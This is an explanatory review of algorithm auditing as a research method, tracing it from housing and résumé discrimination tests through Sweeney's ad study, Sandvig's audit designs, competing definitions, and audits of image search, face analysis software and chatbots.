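# Algorithm auditing as a research method: definitions, techniques and systematic reviews

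## From housing discrimination tests to tests of software

An algorithm audit is an empirical study of what a working algorithmic system does, usually to find out whether it behaves harmfully. The system might be a search engine, a social media feed, an online shop, or a program that places advertisements or sorts job applications. Most auditors are outsiders, mainly academics and journalists, who cannot see the code or the company's data. They can submit an input, such as a search query or a user profile, and record the output, which researchers call black-box access. An auditor can still learn a good deal by changing one feature of the input, repeating the request and comparing the outputs.

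Much algorithm auditing examines ranking, which is how a system orders items such as web pages in search results, and personalization, which is how it changes what it shows according to who users are, where they are or what they did before. Northeastern University's *Study* (2014), a news report on work by the university's researchers, describes personalization on the travel site Priceline. People who had clicked on or reserved cheap hotel rooms got slightly different results, in a different order, from people who had chosen expensive rooms or clicked on nothing. Another travel site, Travelocity, reordered its hotels for visitors on Apple's mobile devices, according to Northeastern University. When a system personalizes its results, what one person sees is poor evidence of what others see. Auditors therefore need to make many requests and plan how to compare the results. They took that plan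 from social scientists who had spent decades testing landlords and employers for discrimination.

### Testers and résumés

In the social sciences, an audit study is a field experiment for detecting discrimination. Researchers send testers or applications that are matched except for one trait, such as race, to people who make real decisions and do not know they are being studied. The researchers then compare how each fares.

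Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, credit the method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s. Those groups had no civil rights statutes to invoke and relied on persuasion, so they worked with researchers to gather evidence of discrimination. The department later expanded the audits nationwide, working with community groups and local researchers, and the results influenced federal policy.

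In a housing test of this kind, a Black tester and a white tester of similar age and appearance ask the same agent about a home and record how the agent treats them. But the testers always differ in more than race. One may be warmer or better at small talk, and the agent may be responding to that. The testers also know what the study is about, so critics can allege that they expected poor treatment and behaved in ways that provoked it.

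Résumés avoid most of these problems. Suppose that researchers write a stack of them and toss a coin to decide whether each applicant is named Emily or Lakisha. The toss is unrelated to the quality of the résumé, the temper of the manager who opens it or the state of the local job market, so these factors are spread about evenly between the two names, and more evenly the more résumés are sent. The difference in callback rates is then the effect of the name plus some chance error, whose likely size statisticians can calculate. A simple comparison of real Black and white job seekers gives no such assurance, because the two groups may also differ in schooling or experience. Human testers don't fully solve this problem either. Researchers can randomly choose which tester goes in first but not which tester is Black, so the two testers may differ in ways other than race, whereas the same résumé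 can carry either name.

The best-known test of this kind is by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago and sent four résumés to each employer. Applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. (Vecchione and colleagues give this as Black applicants being about 50% less likely to get a callback, which overstates it; 50% more for one group is a third fewer for the other.)

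Résumé tests have limits, and some also apply to software tests. A name may signal things other than race to an employer, and a callback is only one step toward a job. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those studies measured outcomes through to the job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback.

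By the early 2010s, social scientists were running audits by email and through online application forms, according to *AI Auditing*, a set of university course slides by Head and Metaxa. One team sent booking requests to hosts on the home-rental site Airbnb and found that hosts were 16% less likely to accept a guest with a Black-sounding name. The requests went through an online platform, but human hosts still decided whether to accept them.

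### An airline's ranking program

The case for testing software predates the web. American Airlines and IBM began work on SABRE, a computer reservation system, in 1951, and it went into service in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were using dedicated SABRE terminals to book seats on most airlines. Staff at American noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the list, even when it was not the best one for the customer. Sandvig and colleagues describe how a group at the airline then chose ranking criteria that favoured American's own flights, a practice employees called "screen science".

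The bias became obvious when agents and rival airlines saw American flights at the top that were much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The Civil Aeronautics Board and the Department of Justice opened antitrust investigations. American's president, Robert Crandall, acknowledged the bias, telling Congress that preferential display of American's own flights was the "competitive raison d'etre" of the system. In 1984 the Board ruled that anyone who asked must be able to see the criteria used to order flights and the weight of each.

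A traveller who got a slightly worse flight would probably never have known. Sandvig and colleagues treat this as an example of the general problem that a ranking can satisfy its users while serving its owner at someone else's expense. Their more recent example is Benjamin Edelman's 2010 finding that Google placed its own health service first for health-related searches. The ranking harmed competing sites, while searchers lost little they could notice. Google changed it after the finding drew publicity.

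### The first audits: prices and names

In 2012 Jakub Mikians and colleagues looked for price discrimination in online shops. As in a résumé test, they held the product constant, varied the buyer's location and characteristics, and compared the prices. They found products whose price changed with these factors, but the study gave little indication of how common such cases were. *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, a 2013 follow-up by Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues, therefore used a browser extension to crowdsource prices from real users. In 2014 the Northeastern researchers tested 16 shopping and travel sites. Most of their experiments found no evidence of price discrimination or of steering customers toward more expensive products, though some of the differences they did find were significant.

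The other early audit began by accident. In 2012 Latanya Sweeney, a professor at Harvard, was searching Google for one of her own papers when she saw an ad from Instant Checkmate, a seller of public records, with the headline "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" She had no arrest record. According to *Auditing Algorithms*, a monograph by Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), she and a colleague then searched for his name and got an ad from the same company that didn't mention arrest. Searches for a few more names suggested a racial pattern.

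To test it, Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, assembled 63 first names, nearly all from lists that earlier researchers, including Bertrand and Mullainathan, had drawn from the birth records of Black and white babies. The ads appeared only for an exact first and last name, so she needed the full names of real people. She collected 2,184 from the web, some by searching for a first name together with a degree such as PhD, and the rest from a site that profiles people with an online presence. Photographs she found along the way confirmed that the first names were good indicators of race (88% accurate for Black-identifying names, 96% for white-identifying ones).

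Over a month in the autumn of 2012 she searched each full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads. She cleared the browser's cache and cookies before each search, typed 1,373 of the names by hand and left the others to a program. The searches produced 5,337 ads, most of them for public records. Instant Checkmate placed more than any other company, and on Reuters it was the only one to use the word "arrest". Sweeney counted its ads as follows:

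| Site | First names | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggestive of arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters | White-identifying | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google | White-identifying | 66 | 53 (80%) |

The commonly quoted figure, that a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to draw an arrest ad, comes from Reuters, where the rates were 60% and 48%. If race made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Google had a bigger disparity, which the percentages don't show. The 835 Black-identifying names drew 366 Instant Checkmate ads there, and the 1,349 white-identifying names drew 66. There were exceptions, such as "Dustin", a white-identifying name for which 81% of the company's ads on Reuters were arrest ads.

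The ads differed by race, but the reason is much harder to establish, partly because this was not a randomized experiment. Each first name came with the surnames of real people Sweeney had found, so she could not randomly assign "Latanya" or "Jill" to the same surname. This matters because the company's founders told her that they gave Google the same ad text for groups of last names, without regard to first names.

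Sweeney left the cause open. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest texts for Black-identifying names, whatever its founders said. But Google also let advertisers submit several texts for one search, gave them equal weight at first, and then showed the text with the most clicks more often. If people clicked on "Arrested?" more readily after searching for a Black-identifying name, the system would have come to show it more for such names without anybody at either company intending it. Google replied to the findings that it "does not conduct any racial profiling" and that advertisers choose their own keywords (AI Incident Database, 2013). Instant Checkmate also denied racial profiling. Both denials could be true under the click explanation. Testing that explanation would have required examining the inside of Google's ad system, which black-box access does not allow.

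### The 2014 proposal

Sandvig and his three co-authors presented their paper at a conference in Seattle in May 2014. They argued that researchers should use audit studies to examine internet platforms on an ongoing basis. They acknowledged that the method did not fit platforms exactly. Some of their designs are not field experiments, and they kept the word "audit" partly for its dictionary meaning, which is one source of later disputes over what counts as an algorithm audit.

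The largest change is in the target. The housing researchers of the 1970s tested many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was, and the result did not depend on any individual landlord. Online, there are often too few platforms to sample. Google's share of web searches ran as high as 98% in some countries, and Sandvig and colleagues thought it silly, or disingenuous, to present a study in such a market as one of "all search engine providers". An audit of one platform is closer to investigative reporting, or to building a prosecution, than to a survey. An auditor can put thousands of questions to the same system, which no landlord would have tolerated, but can infer little about other systems from the results.

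Audits of software also need different tools. Applying for a flat is much the same everywhere, but every platform has its own interface and sign-up procedure. Researchers need more than a handful of tests to detect a statistical pattern, so they generally have to build software to run them on each platform they study, and little of it can be reused on other platforms.

A company that learns it is the sole subject of a discrimination study may also resist, since it has lawyers and controls the system under test. Sandvig and colleagues expected organized corporate resistance, "particularly so from the guilty". Sweeney had already met some, and in her acknowledgements she thanks two members of Harvard's legal office for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats". Because online advertising is so easy to change, she captured a further round of ads from 30 websites before she announced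 anything. Legal obstacles were a major concern in the 2014 proposal as well.

Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs:

- **Code audit:** researchers obtain the program itself and examine it.
- **Noninvasive user audit:** ordinary users answer questions about their normal use of a platform, or share records of it.
- **Scraping audit:** a script sends the platform repeated queries and stores the results.
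- **Sock puppet audit:** programs pose as users, with differences between them that the researchers control.
- **Crowdsourced audit:** hired or volunteer humans act as the testers.

The résumé test was persuasive because the researcher decided which tester had which trait, and only the sock puppet and crowdsourced designs keep that control. The noninvasive and scraping designs, as their inventors concede, involve no random assignment, so a difference in the results may have many causes. Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, largely for legal reasons, because platforms forbid automated use and a paid human who types in searches is unlikely to break that rule.

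The list has remained in use, with amendments. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits, sorts studies by a version that omits the noninvasive user audit and adds the "carrier puppet", a simulated user whose actions affect real users. Researchers have since used sock puppets to study housing, where the audit method began. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues used them to test housing sites, for which they saw no equivalent of the rigorous practices that researchers had developed for auditing landlords offline.

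## What counts as an algorithm audit

The five designs in the 2014 proposal are varied, and researchers have since tried to define an algorithm audit in a sentence or two. A study of police face recognition is an algorithm audit under some of these definitions but not others, so any count of audits depends on the definition used.

### Functionality and impact

*Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems* (Mittelstadt, 2016) gives one of the earliest definitions of auditing: "a process of investigating the functionality and impact of decision-making algorithms". The definition does not specify who investigates, by what method, or whether the system must already be in use. Mittelstadt was writing about search engines and feeds that tailor political content to each user, and he proposed auditing as an ethical duty of the companies that run them.

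Functionality auditing examines how an algorithm works. A successful audit lets the auditor predict the result for a new input and explain why the algorithm produces it. Mittelstadt lists three stages: checking that the algorithm is mathematically correct, that the code implements it as specified, and that the operator has configured the system to give accurate results. Reading the code sometimes helps, but code written by a large team over years may take too much effort to untangle, and some biases appear only when the program processes particular data.

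Impact auditing examines what effects an algorithm's outputs have, how severe they are and how common they are. If Amazon shoppers shared time-stamped prices for the same product, for example, they could detect personalized pricing, but they would not learn why the prices differed or why only some customers were affected. Sweeney's study of arrest ads was an impact audit in this sense, since it established a difference without determining the cause.

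Mittelstadt thought auditing was infeasible unless regulators compelled the companies or the companies cooperated. That is more plausible for audits of functionality than for audits of impact, since Sweeney had collected her ads without compulsion or cooperation. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) uses his definition but discusses only "adversarial" audits, which the algorithm's creators have not commissioned, although Mittelstadt was addressing those companies.

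### Fixed models and repeated queries

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, define an audit more narrowly, as collecting and analysing outcomes from "a fixed algorithm or defined model within a system" using a mock user population. This definition suits their subject, commercial software that analyses faces. An earlier study by Buolamwini and Gebru, *Gender Shades*, had tested three companies' products on photographs of people of different sexes and skin types. One product, Face++, had an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini tested products again to see whether companies had narrowed such gaps after being named publicly. The photographs serve as the mock users, and comparing two rounds is informative only if the auditor knows which version of the product each round tested.

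The two conditions fit a social media feed much less well. The feed's ranking changes whenever the company updates it or the user clicks on something, so there may be no fixed model to test. The word "mock", read literally, also excludes studies in which real people share what a system shows them, such as the 2013 price study that Mikians and colleagues ran with a browser extension.

Metaxa and colleagues define an audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output in order to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, quote a version that adds "systematically". Repeated, systematic queries matter because one arrest ad next to one name is no evidence of a racial pattern, which appears only across thousands of searches. Metaxa and colleagues distinguish an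 audit, which ends in a conclusion about the whole system, from a software test suite, which gives a pass or a fail for each test case.

They add two conditions. First, the auditor must study the system rather than its users. This rules out A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different groups and compares what people do. Second, the auditor must work from outside, without access to the system's internals and possibly without the owner's knowledge. Taken strictly, this excludes the code audit, the first design on the 2014 list, although Sandvig and Karahalios co-wrote both papers.

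### Bandy's four conditions

To sort hundreds of papers, Bandy used a four-part definition of an algorithm audit: "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior".

An *empirical study* is a quantitative or qualitative experiment or analysis that produces evidence-based claims with well-defined outcome measures. An opinion paper qualifies only if it has a substantial empirical component. The definition does not require repeated queries or mock users, so a study that examines code can qualify.

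An *algorithmic system* is any combination of people and software that at least one algorithm influences. TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, therefore counts, even though customers decide whom to hire. But a study must test the algorithm to count as an algorithm audit. Bandy excluded a study of gender disparities in participation on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, because it did not explore what the site's algorithms contributed to those disparities. By the same reasoning, the Airbnb experiment with Black-sounding names is an audit study but not an algorithm audit, because it tested the hosts' decisions.

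A *public* system is one in commercial use or in a public setting such as policing, education or transport, even if people can't operate it themselves. A later review, *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024), keeps the rest of Bandy's definition but narrows this part to "public-facing" systems, which people can interact with directly. This includes Google Search but excludes police face recognition. The review uses the narrower definition because it examines which countries and languages auditors neglect. Researchers anywhere can in principle query a public-facing system, so differences in access should not explain the gaps. The limit is sensible for that review, but it doesn't show that studies of police software aren't audits.

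*Problematic behavior* is behaviour that causes or might cause harm. Bandy recognizes four types: discrimination (unequal treatment of people), distortion (misleading selection of media), exploitation (misuse of content or personal data) and misjudgement (wrong predictions or classifications). A study that looks for harm and finds none still counts. This condition is the loosest of the four because misjudgement covers errors as mild as labelling a political news story as sport, so almost any accuracy test of a system in use could qualify. It is also partly circular, since Bandy derived the four types from the studies that had already passed the screening.

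### Five borderline cases

The table applies the definitions to five kinds of study. Some answers are explicit in the sources. The others are inferred from the wording, and a reader could dispute them.

| Study | Mittelstadt | Raji and Buolamwini | Metaxa and colleagues | Bandy | Urman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a police face-recognition system for bias | Yes | Yes, for a fixed version | Only if outsiders can query it | Yes | No |
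| Survey of how users feel about a feed | Doubtful | No | No | No | No |
| Test of a simulated recommender | Probably | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Company's internal A/B test | If it examines the algorithm's effects | No | No | If it looks for harm | If it looks for harm |
| Benchmark run on a public chatbot | Doubtful | Yes, for a fixed version | If it looks for a deficiency in the whole system | If it measures harmful behaviour | If it measures harmful behaviour |

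Police software raises a practical problem as well as one of definition, because outsiders can seldom send it queries. Some audits of government algorithms do exist, although Urman, Smirnov and Lasser say there are none. Bandy's review includes a 2019 study by Tolan and colleagues of a criminal justice system in Catalonia, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, cites a 2022 audit of live face recognition in London.

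The survey is harder to classify than the row of noes suggests. The 2014 list included a noninvasive user audit, and *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) says this type of audit may use surveys of people's experiences to help infer how a system operates. Answers about what people saw are therefore some evidence about the feed, but answers about how they felt are mostly evidence about the people themselves. Bandy excluded an interview study of a neighbourhood "walkability" score for that reason.

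Liu and colleagues both audited YouTube's controls for removing unwanted recommendations and surveyed people about them, and the results differed. In August 2022, their simulated users tried several ways of clearing an unwanted topic from the homepage. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88% of such recommendations on average. But in the survey of 300 American adults, people who knew of that button thought it less effective than "Don't recommend channel". They may have been right about their own feeds, since an earlier experiment with real users had also favoured the channel button. Even so, the survey measured people's opinions of the buttons rather than the buttons' effects.

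Some researchers now want to examine an algorithm and its users together, and Lam and colleagues coined the term "sociotechnical audit" for a study that does this. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) applies the idea to timelines on Twitter/X. In a study of online advertising summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers spent a week recording the ads that participants saw, which they called the algorithm audit. In the second week they deliberately broke the targeting and measured how people responded. They called this the user audit, extending the term "audit" to studies of the people an algorithm affects.

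Bandy excluded a study by Möller and colleagues that tested hypothetical recommendation algorithms for echo chambers. Such a simulation can show what a type of algorithm would do under stated assumptions, but it is not evidence of what any platform does. Mittelstadt's definition is broader on this point because it includes functionality auditing during development.

The monograph and the two reviews disagree on whether A/B tests count as audits. Metaxa and colleagues exclude them because they study users and because they are internal work. Bandy includes a LinkedIn study by Geyik and colleagues that tested a new ranking of job candidates. The new version gave gender-representative results for 95% of searches, against 50% for the old one, and LinkedIn then adopted it for recruiters worldwide. Urman and colleagues also include this study, in a separate "platform-led" category with experiments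 by Twitter and Alibaba. Reviewers can only find the tests that companies publish, which may well be the ones that make the companies look good.

A chatbot benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. It fits Raji and Buolamwini's definition best, provided that the tester records which version of the model answered. Under Bandy's conditions, whether a benchmark counts as an audit depends on its content. A benchmark for racial stereotypes in a widely used chatbot qualifies easily, but a set of algebra problems qualifies only if every wrong answer counts as a misjudgement.

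### Does an audit need an experiment?

Vecchione and colleagues point out that algorithm auditing remains closely connected to the social-science audit study, but that researchers use the term somewhat loosely for a variety of methods. The older studies were experiments, whereas many algorithm audits are observational, meaning that the auditor records what a system does without assigning experimental conditions. The objection to calling observational studies audits is that they lack the control that made the résumé test persuasive.

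Studies called algorithm audits do not always fit the published definitions. Metaxa and colleagues describe audit studies as randomized controlled experiments in the field and algorithm audits as a subset of them, but their opening example, Sweeney's study, was not randomized. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) cites their definition for a study of r/popular, a feed of trending posts on the discussion site Reddit. The researchers collected the feed for 11 months and analysed its rankings. Because everyone can see this feed, they needed no simulated users and had no contrasting profiles to compare. *Auditing of AI* (2024) places *Gender Shades* among social-science audits, although skin type cannot be randomly assigned to photographed faces.

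A study without randomization can arguably still be called an audit, because the word also has the ordinary dictionary meaning of a systematic inspection. Sandvig and his co-authors relied on this meaning in 2014. An accountant's audit doesn't involve randomization either.

The reply successfully defends the name, but it does not strengthen any causal claim. Some findings don't need one. A police force considering Face++ in 2018 had good reason to reject it on the error rates alone, whatever caused them. Showing that skin colour itself produced the errors would take more evidence, since the photographs might also have differed in lighting or pose. Researchers can also establish a cause without running an experiment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points to natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes conditions for some cases and not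 for others. The label "audit" is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, and readers have to check each study's design.

### Research, compliance and internal audits

The dictionary reply implies that the researchers' own use of "audit" is odd, because in accounting and engineering an audit usually checks something against a standard. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) reports that the IEEE, an engineers' association, defines a software audit as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to the applicable rules, plans and specifications. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) calls the researchers' usage "non-conventional" and warns that others could apply the word to something entirely different and benefit from the legitimacy scholars have given it.

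In a research audit, researchers choose what to measure to answer a question, whereas a compliance audit checks whether a system meets a requirement. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) gives a mathematical example of a compliance audit. The auditor gives the same inputs to a platform's filtering algorithm and to a baseline algorithm, then tests statistically how far apart the outputs are. The platform fails if the difference exceeds a threshold for even one input. The auditor's main choice is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, and a higher rate makes the audit stricter. The test needs only black-box access to the platform's algorithm. A research audit could use the same technique, but a compliance audit defines failure in advance.

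*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) calls the two approaches "Bobby" and "Sherlock" audits. A Bobby audit checks whether a well-defined rule is being followed, like a police officer looking for badly parked cars. A Sherlock audit investigates a loosely defined question and generalizes from the examples it finds. Sweeney's was a Sherlock audit because there was no rule about arrest ads to check. A Bobby audit should give a court a clearer answer, but it cannot find harms that no rule covers.

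What counts as an audit also depends on the quality of the rule that defines it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* examined the first round of these audits for recommender systems and found that platforms and auditors had developed their core definitions and methods separately, so auditors judging the same requirement expected different things. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which weighs DNA evidence, and concludes that an audit can arguably comply with a standard without achieving what the standard's creators intended. The result is "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, the word "audit" in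 a legal text may mean a rigorous independent review or only a company's assessment of itself.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* proposes a framework for internal audits, in which companies audit their own algorithms during development. Staff can inspect code, data and decisions that outsiders never see, and can catch a fault before it harms anyone. But they work for the company, which may keep the findings to itself. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini find audits in general "poorly defined" and distinguish first-, second- and third-party auditors. These are roughly a company's own staff, its contractors, and outsiders with no contract.

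### The word in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who study platforms still use "audit" much as Metaxa and colleagues did. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, starts from a definition about harm to people's rights and interests, but it follows a similar procedure of posing a question, building user profiles, simulating their behaviour and examining what the platform shows them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) recommends adding such tests to compliance audits under the Digital Services Act, because conventional methods do not easily capture how an adaptive system behaves over time.

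In work on the companies that build the most capable AI models, "audit" usually means something closer to a financial audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers third-party assessment of these companies' safety and security practices. It proposes graded levels of assurance and, unlike black-box testing, calls for deep access to information. An appendix discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay the auditor. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides internal auditing into three levels: the model's behaviour, the technical and organizational systems around it, and the governance processes that authorize its use, which an auditor might review without ever querying the model.

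*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* adopts a definition by Birhane and colleagues that is broad enough to cover most work called algorithm auditing. It defines an audit as any independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. The target can be a feed, a model or a whole organization, and the definition doesn't require a particular method.

Many studies that repeatedly query a chatbot to look for bias or misinformation go by other names, such as "evaluation" or "benchmark". Urman and colleagues searched for terms from algorithm auditing and suspect that they therefore missed many tests of generative AI. A search for "AI audit" in 2026 would miss studies too, and it would also return papers that propose inspections of companies but contain no test of an algorithm.

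## Querying a system directly and reading its code

Sandvig and colleagues proposed five audit designs, two of which, the scraping audit and the code audit, involve no real or simulated users. Urman and colleagues call a scraping audit a non-personalized scrape because its script doesn't model any particular kind of user.

### The steps of a scraping audit

Feng and Shah (2022) describe their scraper step by step in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, a study of how often women appear in image search results for different jobs. They chose ten occupations and searched for each one twice, once by name and once with "United States" added. They used Google and search engines from China, South Korea and Russia.

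An auditor then has to keep everything else constant. Search engines adjust results to the searcher's location, for example, so the queries should all come from one place, in one language and at about the same time. Feng and Shah's script also opened the browser in private mode, which starts without cookies from earlier browsing.

The script put each search term into the engine's web address, opened the page, scrolled to load more images, and saved the page with its images. It then numbered the images in the order the engine displayed them. The researchers collected up to 200 images for each query and more than 18,000 in all. Some platforms have a programming interface (an API), through which a script can request data without opening a web page. That is easier, but public interfaces may not provide the data an auditor needs, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for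 regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021). A scraper that reads web pages can collect whatever a visitor sees, but a small change in a site's layout can break it.

After collecting the output, the auditor labels it, in this case by recording whether each picture shows a man or a woman, and finally compares it with a benchmark. Purely descriptive studies do not need a benchmark. For example, a journalist at *The Atlantic* queried Netflix's web addresses one after another and found 76,897 categories of film, including "Critically-acclaimed Emotional Underdog Movies". But to call a result biased, an auditor has to specify what an unbiased result would look like.

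### Image search and the labour market

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared the share of women in Google's image results for each occupation with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of the share of women working in it.

Many of the Bureau's categories don't work as searches. Kay and colleagues dropped compound ones, such as "Musicians, singers, and related workers", and jobs with gendered names, such as tailor and seamstress. That left 96 occupations. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google images for each and had three paid workers label every image. They then dropped more occupations because of the images returned. "Dishwasher" mostly returned machines, "baker" returned people named Baker, and "firefighter" returned dark silhouettes in uniform whose sex the labellers couldn't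 agree on. The remaining 45 occupations had a mix of men and women that did not differ significantly from that of the Bureau's full list of 535.

On average, women appeared slightly less often in the images than in the jobs. Kay and colleagues estimated that women would appear in about 45% of the images for an occupation that is half women, with a margin of error from 39% to 48%. They also found some evidence that the images exaggerated stereotypes by making jobs dominated by one sex look even more so, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. Both effects reduced the share of women shown in male-dominated jobs, while in female-dominated jobs they roughly cancelled out.

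Results for individual jobs varied widely around the averages. Women made up 11% of the people pictured for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives, and 25% of the authors pictured but 56% of real ones, the University of Washington (2015) reported. Women were overrepresented in images of telemarketers, at 64% of the people pictured and 50% of those in the job. For nearly half of the occupations, including engineer and pharmacist, the two figures were within five percentage points of each other. An auditor who searched for only a few occupations could therefore have found anything from severe bias to almost none, depending on which ones they chose.

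The benchmark matters just as much. The share of women in the images for "engineer" was close to their share of the profession (13%), so the results were accurate by labour statistics but badly skewed by a standard of equal numbers of men and women. Kay and colleagues discussed both standards and did not choose between them. A third benchmark is the stock of pictures on the web. As they pointed out, a search engine that faithfully represents a biased web will return biased results. Their audit could not separate the effect of Google's ranking from that of the available photographs, so it measured a skew in the results without showing that the algorithm had caused it.

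Auditors who compare a system with labour statistics still have to choose which figures to use. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, took 46% as the share of women among cleaners, which combines janitors (about 29% women) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%). A system that never drew a woman as a cleaner would be off by about 29, 46 or 89 percentage points, depending on which figure the auditor chose. Some job names don't match any official category. For "laborer", *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) counted everyone in jobs that involve a lot of manual work.

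The 2013 results are now out of date, and later tests have produced mixed results. Pew Research Center (2018) used image-recognition software and 2017 labour data, and found that women were still somewhat underrepresented in most of the jobs it examined. According to Feng and Shah, Google changed its results for "CEO" and some other occupations after the study by Kay and colleagues attracted attention. The University of Washington reported that by the time of Feng and Shah's study, a search for "CEO" returned a share of women that matched the current statistics. But "CEO United States" returned almost all men, and "CEO UK" returned only men. Even "CEO" and "chief executive officer" gave noticeably different shares of women.

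Feng and Shah concluded that search engines had fixed individual queries without fixing the system. A researcher who had only repeated the original search would have concluded that Google had solved the problem. Feng and Shah's conclusion is plausible, but their data don't prove it, because adding a country to a search also changes which pages match it.

### Gender Shades

In an audit of face-analysis software, the queries are photographs and the benchmark is the correct answer. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++. Each product takes a photograph of a face and returns a guess at the person's sex. (This is a different task from face recognition, which identifies who the person is.)

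The existing sets of test photographs were poorly suited to finding gaps between groups. In IJB-A, a set released by the US government, 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. (A caption in *Gender Shades* attributes the 4.4% to a different set, but the paper's totals show that it belongs to IJB-A.) If a product misclassified 34.5% of those women, these errors would add only 1.5 percentage points to its overall error rate on IJB-A, which a buyer could easily overlook.

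Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because their parliaments had relatively many women and because the populations of the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale. The researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker, and determined sex from names, titles and appearance. This gave them four subgroups of usable size: darker-skinned women (21%), darker-skinned men (25%), lighter-skinned women (23%) and lighter-skinned men (30%).

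Face++'s error rate was about 43 times as high for darker-skinned women (34.5%) as for lighter-skinned men (0.8%). Random guessing would have been wrong about 50% of the time. Across the three products, the highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Separate tests by sex and by skin type would have made the gap look smaller, because each would have averaged darker-skinned women with a group that the software classified more accurately.

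Official portraits have steady lighting and a fixed pose, so the test was easier than most real uses. Skin type also almost coincided with continent. About 86% of the African parliamentarians had darker skin, compared with 3% of the Europeans, so differences in how parliaments photograph their members could account for some of the gap. Only South Africa's parliament, where 79% of members had darker skin, is mixed enough among the six for a good comparison within one country.

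Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other subgroup. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified about 31% of the darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified about 23%.

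The contrast suggests that public criticism prompted the three companies to act, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Amazon and Kairos were tested only once and may have been improving as well. The second test also used the same photographs as the first. The three companies had a strong incentive to check their new versions against those photographs, so the improvement may have been smaller on other pictures.

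Feng and Shah later tested five face-analysis services, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Face++, on ordinary pictures because they needed to count the women in their image search results. Compared with human labellers, only Amazon's service was accurate enough to use. Its estimates of the share of women were within 15% of the human ones when it found faces in more than half of the images. For the other searches, the researchers used human labellers.

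Amazon's product did best in this test after doing worst on darker-skinned women in 2018. The two results are compatible because Feng and Shah measured the share of women in a whole batch of pictures, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, and did not break the errors down by skin type. Their test therefore cannot show whether the gap that *Gender Shades* found has closed.

### Prompts as queries

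Audits of chatbots and image generators follow the same steps, with prompts as the queries. The main difference is that their output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a picture of a man the first time and a woman the second. An auditor therefore has to send each prompt many times, in a new conversation each time, and report how often each result occurs.

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, adapted the design that Kay and colleagues had used for image search. They asked four language models to generate a profile of a worker in the United States, including the person's gender and ethnicity, for each of 41 occupations. They repeated each request 10,000 times, or 1,000 times for DeepSeek, and compared the results with labour statistics for 2023. (The paper gives a total of over 1.5 million profiles, although these numbers come to about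 1.3 million.) Since the models stated each person's gender and ethnicity, nobody had to guess them from a picture.

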